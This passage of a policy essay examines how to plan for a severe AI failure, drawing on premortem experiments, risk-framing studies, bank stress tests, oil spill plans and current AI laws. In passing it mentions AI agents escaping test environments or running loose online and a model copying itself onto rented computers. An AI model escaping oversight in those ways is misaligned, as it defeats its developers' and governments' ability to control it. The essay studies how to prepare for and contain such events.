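Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence by comparing premortems with brainstorming. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, each had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of experts could check which teams had found the rare problems that actually occurred. The panel didn't know which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more of those problems and more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes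 to the plan. Because the comparison was between teams, the effective sample was only about 17 to 25.

An experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors supports the same conclusion. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports that auditors who did a premortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

*SIMMER* (2026) tests a similar method on AI models, using a prompt that makes a model check for possible failures before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, the prompt reduced failures in GPT-5.4's plans by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, or 0.18 from an average of 0.55 per plan. The study measures failures in the plans rather than anyone's confidence in them, but a model following a checklist is a poor guide to how officials behave in a meeting.

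### Stating the risk over a longer period

A premortem sets the probability aside, while a longer time frame makes it look larger. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports online experiments in which participants started with $95 and chose between paying 45 cents and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Some saw the risk described as 1% per round, and others as 26% over 30 rounds. Later experiments presented a similar choice as flood insurance, with each round representing a year. The researchers paid about one participant in 100 according to their choices.

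The table gives the estimated share of participants who chose protection in the first round.

| Experiment | Participants | Shown 1% for one round | Shown 26% over 30 rounds | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58.4% | 70.1% | 11.7 |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 77.4% | 15.2 |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried into later rounds | 1,051 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 12.5 |
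| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 72.0% | 77.7% | 5.7 |
| Flood insurance, comparing five time frames | 1,081 | 55.6% | 72.9% | 17.3 |

Even a short period was enough in the last experiment, where a 5% chance over five years raised purchases by 14.1 points. The researchers detected no difference between the effects of 5, 10, 30 and 200 years.

The effect lasted through all 15 rounds, even though most participants saw at most one flood. But they completed the rounds in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether a longer time frame would still influence someone years later. Among the residents of flood-prone counties, the effect disappeared in the round after a flood, possibly because insured people tended to drop their coverage then.

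The larger 30-year figure might also mislead people into buying insurance. To test this, Chaudhry and colleagues showed some of the flood-prone residents both the annual and 30-year figures. Averaged over all rounds, this group's purchase rate was 3 percentage points higher than that of residents who saw only the annual figure, and 2.2 points lower than that of residents who saw only the 30-year figure. The longer time frame therefore seems to both inform and sway people.

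A longer time frame doesn't make people more selective, however. When the researchers raised the premium to nearly three times the expected loss, fewer people bought insurance, but the 30-year figure still increased purchases by about as much. Some of those buyers may have disliked risk enough to accept the price.

The fairest presentation would count cost and risk over the same period. Over 25 years, the $20 million-a-year plan in the base case would cost $500 million and save an expected $2.5 billion, ignoring discounting. The plan is worth five times its cost, the same ratio as over one year. Comparing the 25-year risk with a one-year cost would make the plan seem worth more than 100 times its cost.

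The official's risk is also much smaller than the one in these insurance experiments. Participants saw a 5% risk of flooding over five years, but at 0.1% a year, the official's cumulative risk would take about 51 years to reach 5%. Restating 0.1% a year as 2.5% over 25 years might have less effect, because 2.5% may still be below some officials' threshold.

In another experiment, reported in *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Close the Flood Insurance Gap* (Bradt, 2020), 331 people made hypothetical choices about flood insurance. Those shown a 30-year flood probability were willing to pay more than those shown an annual one, and adding pictures of recent American floods raised that amount further. A short lesson on how to interpret the annual probability reduced what people would pay.

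### When imagining a failure makes it seem likelier

The pictures made people willing to pay more, even though they contained no new evidence about the risk to the imaginary house. A detailed premortem could similarly raise an official's probability estimate without adding evidence.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how hearing about an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it was. In one design, described in MediaCat's *I knew it all along*, participants read 150 words about a historical event, such as a battle, with four possible outcomes. Some were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred. Everyone then said how likely each outcome would have seemed beforehand. Those who had heard an outcome were on average 11% more likely to say they would have expected it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that this happened even when the reported outcome was false, and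 that people were mostly unaware of the effect.

People in a premortem know that the failure is imaginary, so the effect on them may be weaker. But listing possible causes could also inflate their estimates. Suppose the official's team thinks of eight ways an AI system could cause a severe failure and gives each a probability of at least 0.1% a year. Added together, these come to at least 0.8%. The $500 million addition to the plan, which breaks even at 0.5%, now looks worth buying, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

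Some exaggeration might help an official who would otherwise treat 0.1% as zero make a better decision. But it is unreliable because it favours whichever disaster the team happened to imagine and could take money from a more useful plan.

A simple precaution is to write down the probability estimate before the exercise and change it afterwards only in response to evidence. Much of what a team learns in a premortem doesn't affect that estimate. If the bank's team discovers that nobody on the weekend shift can suspend the payments agent, it has learned that a theft would cost more than it had assumed and that a response plan would save more, but not that a theft is more likely.

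The team could also imagine that it made the opposite mistake, with 20 years having passed without an AI emergency and the country having wasted its money, and then explain how that happened. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a similar prompt, which has an AI forecaster suppose first that the consensus forecast was far too high, then that it was far too low.

### Whether anyone carries out the plan

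In the most direct test of whether premortems lead to action, people who had done one were less confident but no more likely to act (Gandhi, 2021, *Problems with Premortems*). The three studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. After the exercise, they had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing more research. The difference in confidence was especially clear in comparison with people who had imagined success.

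They were also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. Such explanations would harm a contingency plan less than a prevention plan, since a government can prepare for a storm it can't stop. But an AI company that blamed its imagined disaster on a slow government response would have found nothing to fix in its own response.

Gandhi's participants worked alone on small personal tasks, and teams may behave differently. Dickinson cites a study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates, in which teams that did a premortem took steps to improve their results during the semester. Army cadets also committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they had done a short premortem. This is some evidence of better performance, but the cadets carried out their plans almost immediately, whereas a government might have to keep an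 AI plan ready for decades.

Records from real projects mostly don't show what teams did after a premortem. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem in about three hours, and wrote down how to handle them. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 74% came from premortems. That figure overstates the technique's contribution, because the premortems were held before other risk identification and could find the obvious risks first. EFCOG counted the risks the teams found but not the measures they carried out.

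Follow-up is particularly difficult for governments. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that news of one could leak and reduce support for a policy, and that participants might use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may make people more candid, but it also prevents anyone outside the group from checking what happened next. British health officials failed to follow up their 2016 coronavirus exercise even though they had a written list of actions.

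The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* advises teams to review their premortem list every three or four months for emerging problems. For an AI response plan, each review could also check that the duty officer is still on staff and the shutdown procedure still works.

None of these experiments followed a government or company long enough to see whether it paid for a response plan and kept it working. A government could test this by having half of its agencies, chosen at random, do a premortem about an AI failure while the rest did an ordinary risk review. Half of the agencies in each group would also be given a named person and a deadline for every action. A year later, inspectors would ask every agency to show that it could suspend an AI system on a Sunday night. The results would show whether premortems lead to more preparation, and whether naming a person and setting a deadline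 has a larger effect.

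## Whether laws that require scenario plans work

Premortems are voluntary, and an official who thinks a severe AI failure is too unlikely to plan for may not want to hold one. Legislators could require a scenario plan, which describes a specified disaster and the response to it. The official would then have to write one however unlikely they thought the disaster was.

Legal requirements could also help where organisations lack an incentive to plan. The $100 billion company in an earlier example had nothing to gain from a plan that averted 1% of a $10 trillion loss, but the threat of a fine would give it a reason to make one. However, someone still has to judge which disasters deserve a plan, and a law only moves that judgement from the official to the legislators. A law can also make an organisation produce a document more easily than it can make the organisation able to respond. Banks,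 public agencies and oil companies have all worked under such rules, with mixed results.

### Stress tests and living wills

In early 2009 investors didn't know which large American banks could survive the recession. Regulators led by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told the 19 largest to estimate their losses over two years, both if the economy did as forecasters expected and if it did worse. The regulators checked the estimates and published results for each bank in May. In the worse scenario the banks would lose about $600 billion, and ten would need a combined $75 billion more in capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Treasury promised to supply whatever the banks couldn't raise, and only one of the ten needed new government money.

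The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests annual. The Federal Reserve chooses the scenarios, runs its own models and can limit the dividends of a bank that does badly. Large banks' capital, relative to their risks, more than doubled between 2009 and 2017, although other new rules required some of that increase.

A stress test leaves a bank with more money to survive a bad year, but it doesn't settle what anyone will do if the bank fails anyway. The same act therefore requires a *resolution plan*, or "living will", which describes how the bank could be wound up without a public rescue. In April 2016 regulators found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible and gave them until October to fix the problems. Wells Fargo didn't fix its plan in time, so regulators stopped it from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies. It produced an acceptable plan within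 months.

Two failures in March 2023 tested these arrangements. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, owned long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve wasn't due to test this one until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because interest rates fell in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022.

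The bank also had a plan for raising cash in an emergency, but according to the Federal Reserve's review, it hadn't tested borrowing from the Fed's emergency facility in 2022. When it needed the money, it couldn't move its collateral into place fast enough. It had sent regulators its first resolution plan only three months earlier. The regulators found no buyer over the weekend, so they protected every depositor, including those above the insurance limit, at an initial estimated cost of $20 billion.

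Credit Suisse had done resolution planning for much longer, as Swiss regulators required, and the regulators had the documents ready to wind the bank up. The government instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. The Swiss finance minister said afterwards that carrying out the plan would have been legal but done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded that the plan could have worked. If ministers won't use a plan, it averts almost none of the loss (*r* in the break-even formula is close to zero), however good it is. Still, Credit Suisse's plan may have helped a little as a fallback while the government negotiated.

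So the bank rules have a better record of making banks hold money than of preparing governments to handle a failure. Even the tests' reliability depends on who designs them. In July 2010 European regulators tested 91 banks, and only seven failed. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

### Worst cases in environmental law

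The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. Under a 1978 regulation, an agency that lacked important information and couldn't get it at a reasonable cost had to analyse the worst case and indicate how likely it was. Opponents of a project could sue if the agency didn't, which left judges to decide whether it had considered a bad enough outcome. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have analysed the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, although the Corps thought such a spill very unlikely.

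The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that had written the regulation, withdrew the requirement in 1986. It had concluded that looking for the worst case bred "endless hypothesis and speculation", since anyone can make an imagined disaster worse by adding another misfortune. Under the replacement, agencies still had to consider catastrophes with a low probability, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. (The council rescinded all its regulations under the act in 2025.)

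The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Opponents of a ski resort in Washington State argued that the Forest Service should have analysed the worst case for the local deer and should have had a complete plan for limiting the damage. The justices unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to worry that the old rule drew attention away from more likely harms and towards highly speculative ones. They also held that the act requires agencies to inform themselves about the damage a project may do, but not to have a finished plan for reducing it.

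This history is evidence against requiring people to plan for "the worst case" without specifying which one. It is weaker evidence against requiring response plans, because the rule required only an analysis, and opponents could use that analysis to delay a project. The 1986 test might also have kept AI out of planning until recently, much as the requirement for evidence helps to keep it out of Britain's risk matrix. The scenario of an AI agent escaping from its developer's test environment would pass the 1986 test now, because it has happened, but the scenario of an AI system seizing control of a country probably wouldn't.

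### Spill plans and fantasy documents

After the *Exxon Valdez* accident, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires anyone operating an oil tanker or an offshore well to have a plan for responding, as far as practicable, to a "worst case discharge". The plan must name a person with authority to act, identify the equipment and crews available by contract, and provide for training and drills. A federal agency reviews each plan.

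BP complied with a 582-page plan for the Gulf of Mexico and a 52-page plan for the *Deepwater Horizon* site. The government approved both the year before the blowout, according to an Associated Press analysis quoted in *Don't Try Contacting BP's Wildlife Expert* (Harper's, 2010). The errors in BP's plan were common to the industry because one small Texas subcontractor had written the plans of five oil companies, according to SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*. Three of the five plans gave a phone number for the same dead scientist. Every company had produced a plan, as the law intended, but in the cheapest way it could find.

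The sociologist Lee Clarke had described such plans a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable*. He calls them **fantasy documents**, plans that have no chance of working but reassure both the public and the people who write them. In University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls searching the public library in Valdez, Alaska, after the 1989 spill. The town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill, although a major oil pipeline ended there.

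The oil industry did have a plan for Alaska, and its figures were very precise. Of every 4,000 barrels spilled:

- 400 would evaporate or weather away
- skimmers would collect 1,000
- another 1,000 would disperse
- 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100

That adds up to 2,500 barrels recovered, or about 63%. Clarke would count 20% as a success and says no response to an open-water spill has achieved it. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where the oil stays still, to a huge spill at sea. Clarke suspected that BP had similarly assumed that shallow-water methods would work a mile down. US government scientists later estimated that skimmers had collected about 3% of the oil from BP's well.

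Clarke gave Grist (2010) a political explanation for why regulators approve plans like this. An honest worst-case plan would have to admit how little anyone could do, which would give opponents of drilling a political opportunity. Clarke said that because the country wants the oil, companies and officials both pretend that the risk is under control. After Clarke made this argument at a conference full of regulators and industry people, a man quietly agreed, but added that "we kind of have to pretend" a response is possible.

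If Clarke is right, a compulsory plan could be worse than none. The official's 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion AI failure is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If a useless plan reassured people into taking slightly bigger risks, and the yearly chance rose to 0.101%, the expected loss would grow by $100 million a year, as much as the good plan in the base case was supposed to save.

### Whether testing makes the difference

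The obvious reply to Clarke is that regulators should test plans, have outsiders audit them and punish companies whose plans don't work. The *Deepwater Horizon* allows a small comparison between practised and unpractised plans. *Contingency Planning*, an early review of the spill's lessons, notes that the crew held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives. But nobody seems to have tested the BP or government plans at full scale for a worst-case discharge. The crew could practise leaving the rig at any time, but no company had the equipment to practise closing a blown-out well at that depth.

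After the spill, the government wouldn't issue new permits for deepwater drilling in the Gulf until a company showed that it could get equipment to cap a leaking well. The same oil companies now shared the cost of that equipment. In July 2012 regulators told Shell to prove that the equipment worked, and crews lowered a cap through nearly 7,000 feet of water onto a simulated wellhead and pressurised it.

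The case is encouraging because the industry and most of its incentives stayed the same. The main changes were that a company couldn't drill without the equipment and that somebody watched it being used. But it took a disaster to bring about these changes, and nobody has yet had to use the cap on a blowout as bad as BP's.

Clarke says some plans are more than fantasies, and gives those of airlines and the chemical industry as examples. Airline staff can report dangers anonymously, and regulators pay attention to the reports. Since the 1990s, US chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances have had to model a worst-case release, though this doesn't prove that the law improved their planning. Both industries can also learn from frequent small accidents. Clarke's examples of fantasy plans are for disasters such as nuclear war and giant oil spills, which are among the hardest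 to respond to, and a severe AI failure may be as hard.

Tests can also become a formality, as they did for European banks in 2010. Britain's pandemic exercises did find real problems, but officials left them unsolved. A commentary from RSIS (2010), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes a similar point about BP, which had planned for a spill but couldn't act on the plan. A test is useful only if a bad result has consequences, such as Wells Fargo losing the right to expand or Shell losing a drilling permit.

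### What AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. Most concern prevention, but the eighth is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The company must review the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't have to plan for any particular incident or hold a drill.

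The company must also follow its own framework. It can be fined up to $1 million for each violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The fines make the company's promises binding but also give it a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to suspending a runaway model within an hour could be fined for taking two, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to make an "appropriate and timely response".

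Legislators considered a more specific requirement in 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, committee amendments would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. Section 22757.12 contains no such duty. Even the amendments would have required only a statement, though an inspector could have checked it.

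The law is more specific about reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell California's emergency services office (Cal OES) about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers and members of the public can submit reports to Cal OES through a secure website, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

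New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Kodama and Chen say it must be more detailed than the one California requires. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, an incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The regulator already supervises banks, and the new office could perhaps require developers to say more about how they would respond to an incident.

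The European Union's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Kodama and Chen list the code's deadlines for first reporting an incident, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and submit a final report with the root cause and any corrective measures. They also commit to writing scenarios for the serious risks they identify, including loss of control. They use these scenarios to assess how dangerous a model is, but don't have to rehearse a response to them.

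Reporting deadlines matter when an AI system acts quickly. OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for four days in 2026. Under California's 15-day deadline, a company that noticed a similar escape immediately could wait until 11 days after it ended to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline would require a report while the agents were still loose.

Some incidents might not have to be reported until harm is confirmed, when it may be too late to intervene. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that the developer who discovers such a theft is unlikely to see the harm it causes later. The European code avoids this problem by requiring a report on a serious security breach within five days, whether or not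 anyone has died.

Even a prompt report is useful only if somebody can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that all three laws rely on the government being able to identify the source of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify the government's own duties. They rated 13 capabilities in a pilot, and a competent government would generally have needed to prepare 12 of them before the crisis began. The Future Society works with officials to test how existing AI laws would work in a national security emergency, but no law requires the officials to take part.

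### The law that requires an exercise

Congress has passed one law that comes much closer to requiring a tested plan. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code, the assessment must list possible threats "including even those that may have very low likelihood", so it can't leave out a threat just because it is unlikely.

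The act also requires a new annex to the federal government's emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are mostly unable to function, and that the military is too busy to help much. Within a year of adding the annex, the emergency agency must lead an exercise to test the strategy. Congress must receive a report on the exercise within another year.

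Only the first part, the assessment, has visibly happened. RAND carried it out (RAND, 2024), covering AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. The department published it in late October 2024 (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). It doesn't appear to have published an annex or a report on any exercise.

The drafting may be partly to blame. The section that requires the annex sets no date for adding it. The deadline for the exercise depends on when officials add the annex, and the deadline for the report depends on when they hold the exercise, so if they never add the annex, neither deadline arrives.

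The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, written by RAND researchers, also restored a condition that Congress had left out. It recommended preparing plans for catastrophic risks where adequate evidence supports the assessment. That condition is sensible for choosing specialised equipment. But the annex covers food, water and power, which people would need after any of the six disasters, so officials could write it without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

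### Proposals before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a broad AI bill that would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a framework that includes their response to critical safety incidents, much as California does. The bill goes further than the state laws in three ways that matter for response, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

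The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to pay for an independent audit each year. The very largest would also need a licensed verification organisation with access to their records at any time. An audit can show whether a company follows its framework, but a vague framework is easy to follow. The bill partly deals with this by directing a new official in the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements must cover incident response, so the official could presumably demand a drill, although the bill doesn't mention one.

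The second is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This would settle in advance a legal question that existing emergency powers leave open. But the orders would apply to developers, so it isn't clear that they would reach a copy of a model running on computers the developer doesn't control.

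The third is the size of the fines, which could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. If a legally required response plan cost a company $20 million a year and the only penalty for not having one were a single $1 million fine, the company would save $19 million by skipping the plan. At $1 million a day, a year without a plan could cost $365 million. Even with a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $36.5 million, which is more than the plan costs.

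For the largest developers, the bill requires the verification organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. An assessor who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could therefore approve a company that had done little to prepare for one.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area, so it could replace New York's deadline before anyone had seen how well that deadline worked. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but the full House had voted on none of them.

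| Rule | What it requires on response | Incident reports | Required test of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published description of the company's approach | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A more detailed published framework | 72 hours | None |
| EU code of practice | Corrective measures after an incident | 2 to 15 days | None |
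| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | A federal strategy for people's basic needs | None from companies | One exercise, within a year of the annex |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Yes, to the Commerce Department | None, unless the department adds one |

Of the five, only the 2022 act requires anyone to test a response. It applies to the government, and its strategy covers looking after people in a catastrophe, not controlling an AI system. None of these rules requires an AI company to show that its response plan works. Some companies hold exercises voluntarily, but they choose the scenarios and don't have to publish the results.

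### What an AI rule would need, and its costs

A rule based on the better parts of this record would have the regulator choose the scenarios, as the Federal Reserve does for banks. Each scenario would be specific, such as a model copying itself onto rented computers on a holiday weekend, to avoid arguments over what counts as the worst case. The regulator would also change the scenarios each year and include some that seemed unlikely, because the 2022 bank tests had banks prepare for falling interest rates just as rates were rising.

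Companies would have to demonstrate their planned response. An inspector might arrive unannounced, ask the duty manager to suspend a model in a copy of the live system, and time how long it took. A company that failed would lose something it valued, such as permission to release its next model, until it passed. The government would also have to hold its own exercises on fixed dates, because otherwise a company might report an escape correctly to officials who didn't know what to do next.

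Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on plans and the government spends $20 million, for a total of $70 million a year. If the plans would avert 1% of a $10 trillion loss, the rule breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.07% a year. At the official's estimate of 0.1%, the expected benefits exceed the costs. If the true figure is 0.01%, the rule wastes $60 million a year, and companies that correctly judged the risk to be tiny still have to pay.

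Testing is probably the most cost-effective part of such a rule. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, tests that cost $10 million in total would pay for themselves by raising the share of the loss averted by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.9% to 1%, for example. Extra scenarios are harder to justify. If a second one cost another $70 million a year, it would have to avert a further 0.7% of the loss to break even. If legislators required a plan for everything to avoid arguments about likelihood, the rule could easily cost more than it saved, and it would encourage AI companies to hire subcontractors like the one in Texas.

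Some drawbacks are harder to measure in money. A detailed plan could show an attacker where a company is weak, which is why California lets companies redact what they publish, but redaction also prevents outsiders from criticising the parts removed. A test can go wrong and interrupt a service that hospitals or banks depend on. A company that trains for the regulator's scenarios may also get worse at noticing other problems.

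Legislators also won't require plans for a risk they treat as zero. Congress required spill plans after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and living wills after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators didn't make oil companies demonstrate a well cap until after BP's well had leaked for 87 days. California acted on AI before any comparable disaster, but it only required companies to describe how they would respond.
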